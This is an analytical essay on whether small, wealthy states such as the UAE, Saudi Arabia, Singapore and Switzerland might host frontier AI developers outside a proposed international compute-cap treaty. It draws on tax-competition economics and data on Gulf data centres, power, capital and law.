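# Small and wealthy states as hosts for AI developers outside an international agreement

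## What does it mean for a state to host AI developers outside an agreement?

Several researchers have proposed an international agreement under which the major powers would cap the computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Like any treaty, it would bind only the states that joined. If the United States and China brought such a cap into force, a company whose models were already among the most capable would have to stop, work below the cap, or find a country that had not signed and would let it continue. The usual candidates are the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland, which are rich and have long experience of attracting foreign firms.

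No such agreement is in force as of early December 2026, and the United States and China, which would have to lead one, differ on whether they want it. On 19 November President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes anything that would "control and stifle" AI, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). President Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Their commitments are much narrower. They have agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) covered in September, and on the principle that humans take part in military decisions that use AI, which the US Treasury Secretary described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military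 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A state that joins the agreement is a party. Every other state is a non-party, including one that joined and later withdrew. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day, and its home state is where it is based before any move. A host state is any state where such a developer has its legal seat, staff, chips or models, so the United States is a host state today. A haven is a non-party that hosts AI work the agreement restricts. Most non-parties would probably never become havens, because nobody would want to do restricted work there. But a state could become one without deciding to, if a foreign customer rented computers there and used them for a training run the agreement forbids.

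### A draft treaty from 2025

What counts as restricted work depends on the agreement's wording. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted a full treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a research organisation whose staff expect that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would lead to catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods. The draft aims to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, so its limits are low.

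The United States and China would lead the coalition. They would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that tracks chips and monitors their use. Other states would join as ordinary parties, and the hope is that nearly all of them eventually will.

The limits concern compute, the processing power of AI chips. One way to measure it is in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. To train a model, a computer runs examples through it, measures the error, slightly adjusts the model weights (the numbers that make up the model) and repeats the process many times. The total FLOP gives the size of a training run, regardless of which machines were used or how long they took. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a trillion trillion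 operations.

The draft measures computing speed against the H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second in the number format that the draft takes as its standard. That is three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. A newer chip with twice the speed counts as two H100-equivalents.

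| Activity | Rule for parties under the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training run from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents | Monitored site only |

The draft's chip limit leaves small groups of chips alone because they would take years to reach the higher training limit of 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s at full speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, or nearly four at half speed, which is more realistic for training. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. A thousand H100s at half speed would pass 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

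A state could host training that violates the agreement without an enormous data centre, though it would need a much larger one to host the training of frontier models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, both already over the agreement's limit. By 2025, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A non-party could therefore host training that every party has banned and still be well behind the best models. The draft makes little allowance for this gap, since parties would presume that any unauthorised development beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence.

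The distance would also shrink. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, as researchers find better methods. If that trend holds, 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2026 would achieve what took 3 × 10^24 FLOP a year earlier. This is why the draft also restricts research into better training methods. It also means a haven with a fixed stock of chips could keep advancing while the parties did not.

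Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that if China paused too, without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest actor would likely take a couple of years. These are rough guesses, and the second depends heavily on who that actor is and what it can buy. A developer that moved its people and models to such a haven would presumably need less time than a local firm starting from behind.

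Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the same worry from the point of view of a party thinking of leaving. In Finke's scenario, the NATO states and China have signed, while some non-parties keep a smaller but real ability to develop frontier AI. None of the four states in question belongs to NATO, so all of them could be non-parties. One non-party then obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and begins to build. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale one would take twelve. Finke therefore recommends letting parties withdraw on four months' notice, so that they can stay ahead. On this view, a single successful haven might be enough to end the agreement. The Scher draft sets a twelve-month notice period and relies instead on denying chips to non-parties and,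 in the extreme case, on action against the site itself.

Finke's cap is also far looser, at roughly the compute one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. Only a state with a very large site could host a violation of that cap, whereas a modest site would be enough to violate a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues expect the influence of the two powers to bring in nearly every state, and Finke thinks all states able to house frontier development would likely sign eventually. They may be right, but the closest precedent is mixed. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it and built nuclear weapons.

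All of this is some way off. MIRI's sketch of how the world might reach its proposed treaty begins with joint declarations and secure lines of communication between officials, and negotiations over limits on training come later. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 is an early step of this kind. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit that month ended without a formal AI agreement.

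### Five things a state can host

The question of whether a state would "host a developer" combines several questions. A frontier developer has a legal seat, staff, chips with a power supply, capital and model weights, and each can be in a different country.

The legal seat is the easiest to move, at least on paper. A company can register in a new country fairly quickly, and that country's company law then applies to it. But its researchers and machines remain under the authority of the governments where they are located. A developer's owner and its researchers can be in different countries, as with Google DeepMind, which has an American owner but has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London.

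Researchers are hard to relocate, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world have the skills for the research they want to restrict. But these researchers can live in one country and run their experiments on chips in another. Because their draft agreement covers research as well as large training runs, a state that hasn't joined could become a haven by hosting a few dozen researchers and no chips.

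Chips tie a developer to a place more firmly than anything else on the list. The largest data centers draw around a gigawatt of power, about as much as a big nuclear reactor produces, which makes them hard to hide and slow to relocate. The host has to provide the electricity, cooling and land. It also has to find a foreign seller for the chips, since none of the four states makes advanced AI chips.

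Capital crosses borders more easily than researchers or chips do. A sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), such as Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, can own part of a Californian developer without any researchers or chips moving to another country. This makes the state an investor but not yet a host. Funding is still part of hosting, because a developer that had lost its American investors and customers would need someone else to pay for its chips.

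Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and copying them leaves the original in place. A relocated developer that had the weights would not need to start again. The lower of the draft's two bans would then be the relevant one, because the draft counts any training of a model from before the agreement as further training, which it limits to 10^23 FLOP. The same thousand H100s would pass that limit in less than two and a half days.

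A state can have one of these things without the others. A common case is a data centre that a foreign company runs. At a Gulf site where an American cloud company owns the chips and rents them out, for example, the host state supplies land and power and collects some revenue, but the people who decide what to train are elsewhere and the weights on the machines belong to the customers. American companies run much of the capacity that the UAE has gained through its chip deals with Washington in roughly this way. The customers may also come from a third country. Chinese companies can rent computing power in overseas data centres without importing anything, and AsiaOne reported that the US Commerce Department moved in mid-November 2026 to restrict their access to advanced chips there.

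A site like that is not a frontier lab, and would not become one when an agreement began. If the operator's home state were a party, its government could order the operator to refuse restricted work. The host government might respond by seizing the building. It would then have a great many chips, but no supplier to repair or update them, and perhaps nobody who had ever managed a training run of that size. The host would be better placed if a developer's staff arrived at the same time with their weights on a drive. A large run outside the agreement requires both the chips and people who can use them, under governments that will not interfere. The number of chips in a country is weak evidence of whether those conditions would be met.

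### Why these four states

The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland come up as possible hosts because each could plausibly supply at least one of the five on a scale that matters to a frontier developer, and each has reasons to stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. Many poorer non-parties could offer a registered office, but few could offer tens of billions of dollars or a city where several hundred highly paid researchers would agree to live.

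Beyond that, these states have less in common than the grouping suggests. The two Gulf states have energy, empty land and very large sovereign wealth funds, and a small circle of rulers can commit all three quickly, but they have comparatively few AI researchers of their own. Singapore has trusted courts, big state investors and a skilled workforce, but it houses about six million people on less land than New York City, so large data centres compete with everything else for space and electricity. Switzerland has strong technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne and a long tradition of neutrality. It has no sovereign wealth fund, and its citizens can force a referendum on a new law, which would make a quick and quiet arrangement with a foreign developer difficult.

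These states are also "small" to different degrees. The UAE has about 11 million inhabitants and Switzerland about nine million. Saudi Arabia has around 35 million, an economy of more than a trillion dollars and a seat in the G20, so it is small only compared with the great powers. Its oil also gives it leverage against them that the other three have less of or lack entirely.

The Gulf states are thus the more natural hosts for chips and capital, and Singapore and Switzerland for a legal seat and staff. A developer might well split its operations between them, with researchers in Zurich, say, and chips near Abu Dhabi. That would ease each state's shortage, but the developer would then depend on two governments staying outside the agreement. The parties could separate the researchers from their chips by persuading just one of them to join.

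## Why would a small, wealthy state want a frontier AI developer?

Governments already court frontier developers, even though no agreement yet gives those companies a reason to leave home. Most analysis of the gains from hosting them concerns American allies that want a share of an American industry. Those gains would look different to a haven, and at least one would become a drawback.

### What a host stands to gain

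The most obvious gain is money. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) lists construction spending, operating jobs and tax revenue as sources. It models a 100-megawatt data centre, about a tenth the size of the largest sites, and values it at roughly $10 billion over twelve years. Not all of this would reach the host, because about 80% of the capital cost is for chips and other computing equipment, which all four states would have to import.

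Leicht makes a larger fiscal argument in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, an essay published in March 2026 after the Pentagon moved to bar the American developer Anthropic from defence contracts. If AI replaces many workers, income tax receipts will fall while profits rise at a few companies. The United States can tax those companies, but most other countries cannot. Even a small share of a frontier developer's taxes might therefore stabilise a host's budget. Leicht concedes that the host would need to offer large tax breaks to compete with American rates, which would reduce that share. The argument also fits Switzerland and Singapore better than the two Gulf states, which do not tax wages and so have no income tax revenue from workers to lose.

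The Gulf states have a different fiscal worry. Unlike Singapore and Switzerland, they will need to replace their income from oil. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, describes AI data centres as central to a long effort to depend less on oil and gas. Data centres suit countries with cheap energy and sovereign wealth funds that can wait decades for a return, since a gigawatt of computing costs $30–50 billion to build.

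Hosting a developer can also give a state bargaining power. Leicht compares compute to oil. Members of the exporters' group OPEC have often held only single-digit shares of world supply, but those shares have made them harder for great powers to coerce. Similarly, a bloc that could switch off 10% of the world's inference compute (the computing that runs trained models for users) could drive up prices everywhere. The threat works best if a frontier developer is using the chips, because few people abroad would notice the shutdown of a data centre that ran only a mediocre national model.

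A haven could ask parties to an agreement for something in return for stopping restricted training, and it would have more to offer if the training had already started. Threatening to stop the training would not worry the parties, because they would be glad to see it end.

Assured access to the best models may matter more to a state that expects to run its economy on them. A government that buys AI from abroad has little recourse if the seller cuts it off, whether because the US government orders it to or for commercial reasons. Leicht proposes having part of the developer inside the country. The government could then shut down the local data centre if the developer broke its contract, and local staff, intellectual property or a stock market listing would give it similar leverage. A state that secured access this way could also avoid the expense of building its own models.

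However, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out, a host does not automatically control the models that a foreign company trains on its soil, and a model that stops receiving updates soon falls behind. The host can harm the developer but cannot force it to keep supplying updated models. With an international agreement in place, hosting a developer outside it would probably be more valuable, because that developer might be one of the few still improving its models, and the host would presumably insist on using them.

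The last of the usual gains is closer security ties. A state that hosts American companies' most valuable machines can reasonably hope that Washington will help defend them. The UAE has gone furthest in pursuing these ties. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in US data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Its ambassador in Washington said in May 2026 that the country was "all in on American tech".

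That hope depends on American approval. If the United States were a party to the agreement, a state that hosted restricted work would be acting against its protector and would risk losing the security tie. Leicht's case also depends on American approval, since Leicht recommends that allies proceed in close communication with Washington and let it limit what moves abroad.

### Why small states undercut large ones

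Economists have studied a similar choice for decades in their work on tax competition. The standard model comes from *Jeux Sans Frontieres* (Kanbur and Keen, 1993). Two countries of different size share a border, and each taxes the same good. Shoppers can avoid their own country's tax by crossing the border, but the trip costs more the further away they live.

In an invented example, the large country has ten million people and the small one has one million. Both are strips of land of equal length, with people spread evenly along them, and everyone buys one unit. A round trip to the border costs $10 from the far end of either country and $5 from halfway. If each government sets the tax that raises the most revenue given the other's rate, the small country charges $4 and the large one charges $7. Three million people in the large country live close enough to the border for the $3 saving to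 cover the trip.

The small country collects $16 million, three quarters of it from foreigners. If it had matched the $7 tax, it would have collected $7 million, all from its own residents. The large country could win its shoppers back by cutting its tax to $4, but it prefers to lose some of them because it would then raise $40 million from ten million people instead of the $49 million it now raises from seven million. A low rate costs the small country little at home and brings in a lot from abroad, and the reverse is true for the large country.

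Yaşar (2025), in *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices*, restates the model in general form. Let θ be the small country's population as a fraction of the large one's, and δ the cost of the longest trip. When production costs are the same in both countries, the small country's tax is δ(1 + 2θ)/3 and the large country's is δ(2 + θ)/3. If the small country is very small, its tax is therefore about half its neighbour's.

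The same example shows why small states resist common rules.

| Arrangement | Small country's tax | Large country's tax | Small country's revenue | Large country's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free competition | $4.00 | $7.00 | $16.0 million | $49.0 million |
| Common tax | $5.50 | $5.50 | $5.5 million | $55.0 million |
| Minimum tax of $5 | $5.00 | $7.50 | $17.5 million | $56.3 million |

Kanbur and Keen found this pattern to be general. The smaller country loses from any common tax rate between the two that competition would produce, while both countries gain from a minimum rate in that range. An AI agreement under which a small state accepts the same cap as the great powers resembles the common tax, because it removes the one thing the small state could offer that its larger neighbours would not.

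The model was built to describe shoppers, but *Limits to Competition* (Agrawal 2024) applies it to anything taxable that can move at some cost, including company profits, capital and people. According to the paper, when only some jurisdictions coordinate, all tax rates rise, and in some cases so does the revenue of those that stay out. An agreement among the major powers would be a severe form of this partial coordination, since a ban is like a tax too high for anyone to pay. The stricter the agreement's limits, the more business a non-party could hope to attract. None of the four states has a frontier AI industry to protect, so permissive rules would do them little harm at home.

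Low taxes attract developers less than this suggests, however. Yaşar shows that if the good is sufficiently more expensive to produce in the small country, its own residents may buy it in the large one. For data centres, delays in supplying power can likewise outweigh tax savings. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million, compared with $338 million for losing the usual state tax incentives. A haven with low taxes but no chips or electricity would attract very little investment. Permission to do what the parties had banned is a stronger offer, because no party could match it.

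### Why few badly governed states become tax havens

If small countries gain from undercutting other countries' taxes, it is odd that more of them do not try it. In *Which countries become tax havens?*, Dharmapala and Hines (2009) compared an existing list of 41 tax havens with other countries to find what distinguishes them, using data mostly from 2004. As expected, the tax havens were small and fairly rich, with an average population of about 1.1 million, compared with 33 million elsewhere.

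Tax havens were also much better governed than other countries. Dharmapala and Hines measured this by averaging five published scores, for political voice, stability, effectiveness of government, rule of law and control of corruption. On a scale where the world average is zero and the standard deviation is one, tax havens averaged 0.73 and other countries −0.13. Dharmapala and Hines left out a sixth score, for the quality of regulation, because some of the surveys behind it include questions about taxes, which would have biased the result.

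They then ran a probit regression on 208 countries and territories to estimate how each characteristic changes the probability of being a tax haven. Better-governed places were more likely to be tax havens, even after the regression controlled for income, population, region and distance from the main sources of capital. For a typical place with under a million people, moving from Brazil's level of governance to Portugal's raised the estimated probability from 26% to 61%. That estimate is based on only 56 small countries and territories and is borderline statistically significant, although the link is statistically stronger in the full sample.

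Low taxes probably attract investors only where they trust the government. Among 28 well-governed countries, each additional percentage point of tax was associated with about 6% less American investment. Among 27 less well-governed countries, the tax rate made no detectable difference. A badly run state that cut its taxes would therefore lose revenue and attract little investment. Income per person in tax havens grew by 3.3% a year from 1982 to 1999, compared with 1.4% for the world.

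Dharmapala and Hines cannot tell whether good government leads countries to become tax havens or the other way round, because the list of havens has barely changed since the early 1980s. The four states are also much larger than the places the 26% and 61% figures refer to, but Laffitte, in *The Market for Tax Havens*, counts two of them, Singapore and Switzerland, among almost 50 tax havens today.

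Trust in the host would probably matter even more to a frontier developer than to an ordinary investor. The host could copy the developer's model weights and seize its chips, and the developer could hardly ask its old home state for help. This favours states with dependable courts and little corruption, but it does not rule out autocracies. When Dharmapala and Hines tested the five scores separately, political voice was the only one with no significant link to being a tax haven.

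### A simple test

Tax competition mostly moves money from one treasury to another. Restricted AI work might also do serious harm, and the host would share in it. A rough test of whether hosting pays, from the state's own point of view, is

B > sH + pL + M

Here B is the state's gain from hosting. H is the expected harm to the whole world that hosting adds, and s is the state's share of that harm. Other states punish the state for hosting with probability p, and L is what it loses if they do. M is the value of the benefits it would have had as a member of the agreement.

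In an invented example, a state gains $8 billion a year from hosting a developer. The expected harm to the world is $1 trillion a year, which could mean a 1% annual chance of losing $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world now produces in a year. The state bears 0.5% of the expected harm, or $5 billion a year, a share roughly equal to the UAE's share of the world economy. Punishment would cost the state $40 billion a year, and membership in the agreement offers it nothing.

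Without punishment, hosting is worthwhile because its benefit of 8 exceeds its cost of 5. A 10% chance of punishment raises the expected cost to 9, which is more than the benefit. Hosting breaks even when the chance of punishment is 7.5%. A benefit from membership in the agreement worth 3 a year would also be enough to remove the incentive to host, without any threat of punishment.

A small state might host a developer even if the world loses 125 times what the host gains, because, as with taxes, most of the harm falls on others. If the host gains 8 units and the world loses 1,000, a state that bore 1% of the harm, about Saudi Arabia's share of the world economy, would lose 10 and decline even without a threat. The United States, with about a quarter of the world economy, would lose around 250.

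H is only the harm that this state adds. If its rulers believe the developer would otherwise go to another haven, they may count the added harm as close to zero and consider only punishment and membership. Several willing hosts could each reason this way, so a second candidate makes the first less cautious.

### When the harm is human extinction

The formula still holds if the harm is human extinction, because the state's small share of the world's loss, s, is everything it has. But the dollar figures don't show that its people would die along with everyone else, however low s is.

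Suppose the state produces $500 billion a year and its rulers value its survival at only thirty years of output, or $15 trillion. A gain of $8 billion a year is then worth taking only if hosting adds less than about 1 in 1,900 to the yearly chance of extinction. Rulers who put the added risk at 1% would expect to lose $150 billion a year and would refuse even if they faced no punishment for hosting. If they put it at one in a million, the expected loss would be a trivial $15 million a year. A small state still gains more per head than a large one would from the same developer and might accept slightly more risk, but this matters far less than whether its rulers believe the danger is real.

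Shared danger may encourage restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites Thomas Schelling's 1960 argument that even rivals may hold back if both want to avoid the same bad outcome. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that when two blocs compete, the more an agreement lowers the risk of catastrophe, the more security a bloc gives up by abandoning it. But this reasoning applies to a small state only if it thinks that hosting a developer would bring the danger back.

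Finke assumes that signatories would consider the risk from AI comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s, partly because states willing to negotiate limits probably hold that belief. By the same reasoning, states that refuse to join may be the least likely to hold it, although a state might also stay out to get better terms.

Belief in powerful AI can also make a state more willing to host a developer. Finke expects signatories to believe that unrestricted development would bring a large and lasting rise in economic growth. A ruler who agreed about the growth but doubted the danger would put B far above 8, and a modest threat of punishment would not deter them.

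### Why a state might decline

Even a government that dismisses the risk of extinction has reason to be wary, because it would rely heavily on one firm. A developer that had already left its home state could leave again with a copy of its weights, and the host would then have chips but few people able to use them. The host would struggle to find a replacement, since most other large technology companies sell to the agreement's parties and would not want to be associated with banned work. This would weaken the host's position in any dispute over taxes or access, and the developer would hold some of the leverage that Leicht describes.

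Data centres have also become military targets. In early March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles struck three Amazon sites, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and disrupted banking and payments (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). In April, Iran's armed forces released a video showing what they said was the location of Stargate UAE, the $30 billion first phase of a planned campus in Abu Dhabi. On 21 July they announced another strike on Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain (The New Arab, *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran*, 2026).

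The UAE is now revising its plans, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. It will probably spread the later phases of the campus across the country, and it is considering putting some facilities underground. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. At that price, full cover for Stargate UAE would cost $1.5 billion, though insurers might not offer it.

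Soliman thinks the attacks will not deter the Gulf states, whose leaders see AI as a national priority and whose defences stopped about 93% of ballistic missiles and 95% of drones. That seems right about their present plans, but those plans have American support. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the sites became targets because Washington treated investment in them as a test of loyalty and then put them to military use. A haven outside the agreement could instead face attack by the parties to it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows for action against a site in extreme cases, and a haven could hardly expect the United States to help defend it.

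A damaged reputation would hurt the host state even if no one imposed a penalty. *Outlaw Heaven*, a conference paper on why states become tax havens, lists renegade status as a disadvantage, though it also treats the weakness of international punishment as a benefit. All four states earn much of their income from foreigners who consider them safe and predictable. Daniel Benaim, a former US State Department official, told Reuters that the Iran war had been an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states, which had long marketed themselves as such. Singapore and Switzerland would have at least as much to lose, because banks and multinationals that chose them for their good standing might reconsider if their governments openly sheltered work that the major powers had banned as dangerous.

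## What can the UAE and Saudi Arabia offer, and what do they lack?

According to Soliman, the Gulf has the largest build-up of computing infrastructure outside the United States and China, though most of it does not exist yet. A developer that moved to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh in late 2026 would find a great deal of money and a government keen to help. But it would also find few working chips and few local researchers, and it would be operating in a region at war.

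### Capacity announced and capacity running

The biggest project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, planned at five gigawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presented it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the work. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, and OpenAI would be its main user.

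The Stargate UAE site had no working capacity in mid-November 2026, according to *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a tracking page that the research group Epoch AI updated on 18 November. The page projects 200 megawatts (MW), or about 253,000 H100-equivalents, for December. Official forecasts have hardly changed since June, when TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase would open before the end of the year.

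The schedule could plausibly slip into 2027. Epoch AI's newest satellite image of the site dates from November 2025, three months before the war began. A similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman, which Epoch AI uses as a guide, is more than a year late.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that the site will reach the full gigawatt in January 2028, by which time it would hold about two million H100-equivalents and have cost $37.9 billion. This assumes that OpenAI still wants the capacity. According to *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, OpenAI has pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad, though it says it is making good progress in the UAE. The Abu Dhabi campus has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase.

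Saudi Arabia started later and has built less. Its main AI company, Humain, belongs to the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain plans more than six gigawatts of data centre capacity, but is building on a much smaller scale. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported in September that construction had begun on the first 100 MW of a campus on the Red Sea coast. In October Humain added 84 MW of Nvidia-based capacity to its plans, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Amazon will offer up to 50 MW with Humain by 2028. It also plans to open ordinary cloud services in the kingdom this month, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026).

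| Project | Announced size | State of the work in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW | First 200 MW due in December, later phases under revision |
| Microsoft expansion with G42, UAE | 200 MW | Planned |
| Humain's programme, Saudi Arabia | More than 6 GW | Mostly planned |
| Oxagon campus, Saudi Arabia | 1.5 GW | First 100 MW under construction |
| Humain expansion with Nvidia | 84 MW | Planned |
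| Amazon capacity with Humain | Up to 50 MW | Due by 2028 |

The Saudi rows probably overlap, but the two headline plans still total 11 gigawatts, while all six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council have about one gigawatt of data centres today. *The gigawatt bubble*, by PwC's consulting arm Strategy&, forecasts that the six states will have at least four gigawatts within five years and warns that the larger danger may be overbuilding.

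G42 also keeps much of its computing capacity abroad. In March 2026, Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* reported that the company had built four times as much capacity in the United States as in the UAE. If the United States joined an agreement, inspectors could enter the data centers there, so the UAE could not offer them to developers trying to avoid the agreement.

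### Electricity

The UAE used 173 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. Its data centres used about 3 TWh of that, an average of 340 MW. Chambers and Partners' legal guide *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026) cites these figures from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which expects data centres to use just over 6 TWh by 2030.

An increase of 3 TWh is surprisingly low. Stargate UAE alone would use nearly 9 TWh a year at full load, not counting cooling, so the increase would cover well under half of it. Yet Epoch AI expects the whole gigawatt to be running two years earlier. The guide does allow for much higher demand under more optimistic assumptions, but the gap suggests that at least one careful forecaster doesn't assume the announced schedule will be met.

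Zanon (2026) points out in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that all five gigawatts would use about a quarter as much power as the whole UAE does now. Solar, gas and nuclear plants are to supply it, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. Humain's six gigawatts would be a smaller burden on Saudi Arabia, using perhaps an eighth of the more than 400 TWh the country generates each year.

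Supplying power to data centres is not easy for either government. In May 2025 the UAE's energy minister called the extra demand "overwhelming", "even for a country like us" (Argus Media, *UAE warns of power crunch as data-demand soars*, 2025). The trade journal MEES notes that the Gulf is adding this load to some of the most heat-stressed power systems in the world. Air conditioning pushes electricity demand to its peak in the same summer weeks when data centres need the most cooling.

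Gulf power is also not as cheap as its reputation suggests. Before the war, industrial users paid around $0.11 per kilowatt-hour, compared with $0.25 to $0.40 in parts of Europe, according to The Next Web. American factories pay $0.08 or $0.09 on average. The Gulf's main advantage is speed, because a ruler who wants a gigawatt connected can overrule neighbours, planners and other customers. A developer with nowhere else to train would care far more about speed than about paying two or three cents more per kilowatt-hour than in America.

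### Capital

Money is the least doubtful part of what the two countries can offer. As of around 2025, Abu Dhabi's state funds manage roughly $1.7 trillion and Saudi Arabia's PIF a little over $900 billion. The Abu Dhabi figure is rough because the emirate's largest fund does not publish its total.

Much of this wealth is already invested in AI. MGX, a state-backed AI investor in Abu Dhabi, raised $49 billion in July 2026 for one of the largest AI funds ever. Fattah and colleagues describe state-backed Gulf entities as significant backers of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. MGX has bought stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Humain invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX acquired it in early 2026.

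These are minority stakes, so the funds can't order a company to move to Abu Dhabi, and most of the other shareholders would live in countries that had joined the agreement. But fund managers who have taken part in a developer's financing rounds know its executives and its costs, and could quickly make a serious offer if an agreement cut off its other investors.

The two states' money may not be enough. At Epoch AI's estimate of $37.9 billion per gigawatt, MGX's new fund could pay for about 1.3 gigawatts of data centres, including chips. But some of the fund's investors may be from party states, which would bar them from funding banned work. Humain's six gigawatts would cost about $227 billion, a quarter of PIF's assets, and much of PIF's money is in Saudi companies and building projects that it could not sell quickly. Humain is now trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from outside investors,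 enough for about 66 MW.

Soliman concedes that the war has tightened Gulf finances but thinks the case for investment still holds. That is probably right for a single developer, because a site big enough to exceed a low cap on training would cost a small fraction of either state's wealth. Only trying to keep pace with the largest American data centres would strain their finances.

### Taxes, visas and courts

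It is easy to set up a company in either state. The UAE has dozens of free zones, districts with their own company registries, where foreigners can own a business outright and pay no corporate tax on qualifying income. The ordinary corporate tax rate is 9%. A frontier developer would probably pay more, because since 2025 the UAE has taxed multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million at a minimum of 15%. The American federal rate is 21%, so the saving would be modest. Saudi Arabia taxes foreign-owned companies at 20%, or at 5% for up to twenty years in its special economic zones, one of which is for cloud computing.

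Researchers would gain more than their employer, since neither state taxes wages. The UAE gives scientists and AI specialists ten-year residence that does not depend on keeping a job, and Saudi Arabia has a similar scheme. American citizens would gain the least, because the United States taxes citizens living abroad on earnings above roughly $130,000 a year.

Two of the UAE's free zones, one in Abu Dhabi and one in Dubai, have English-language courts that follow the common law. A developer could sign its contracts there and expect a competent judge in a dispute over rent or electricity. It would have less protection in a dispute with the state, because UAE criminal law still applies in both zones and the family that governs Abu Dhabi also controls G42, which probably owns the chips.

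Existing AI rules would place few constraints on a developer that moved to either country. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has a general AI statute or a limit on the size of a training run. In July 2026 the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority launched a risk management framework, which Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) describes as a national reference to guide government and private bodies. The kingdom's earlier guideline on generative AI is also non-binding.

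### A data centre under foreign law

Saudi Arabia has gone further by drafting a Global AI Hub Law, which it put out for consultation in April 2025. The idea comes from the data embassy, a data centre in one country that operates under the law of another. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed the first one in 2017, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*.

A hub could be a whole data centre or a physically separate section of one, as Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) sets out who would run it and under which law:

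- In a private hub, a foreign government (the "guest country") would be the only operator.
- In an extended hub, an authorised company would serve itself or others under the guest country's laws.
- In a virtual hub, a local provider would run the machines, but a foreign state would have jurisdiction.

The law is still a draft, according to *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide by the law firm CMS. CMS adds that the draft does not regulate AI, despite its title. The draft covers who has authority over stored data, and it is unclear whether foreign law would also govern a training run on the same machines.

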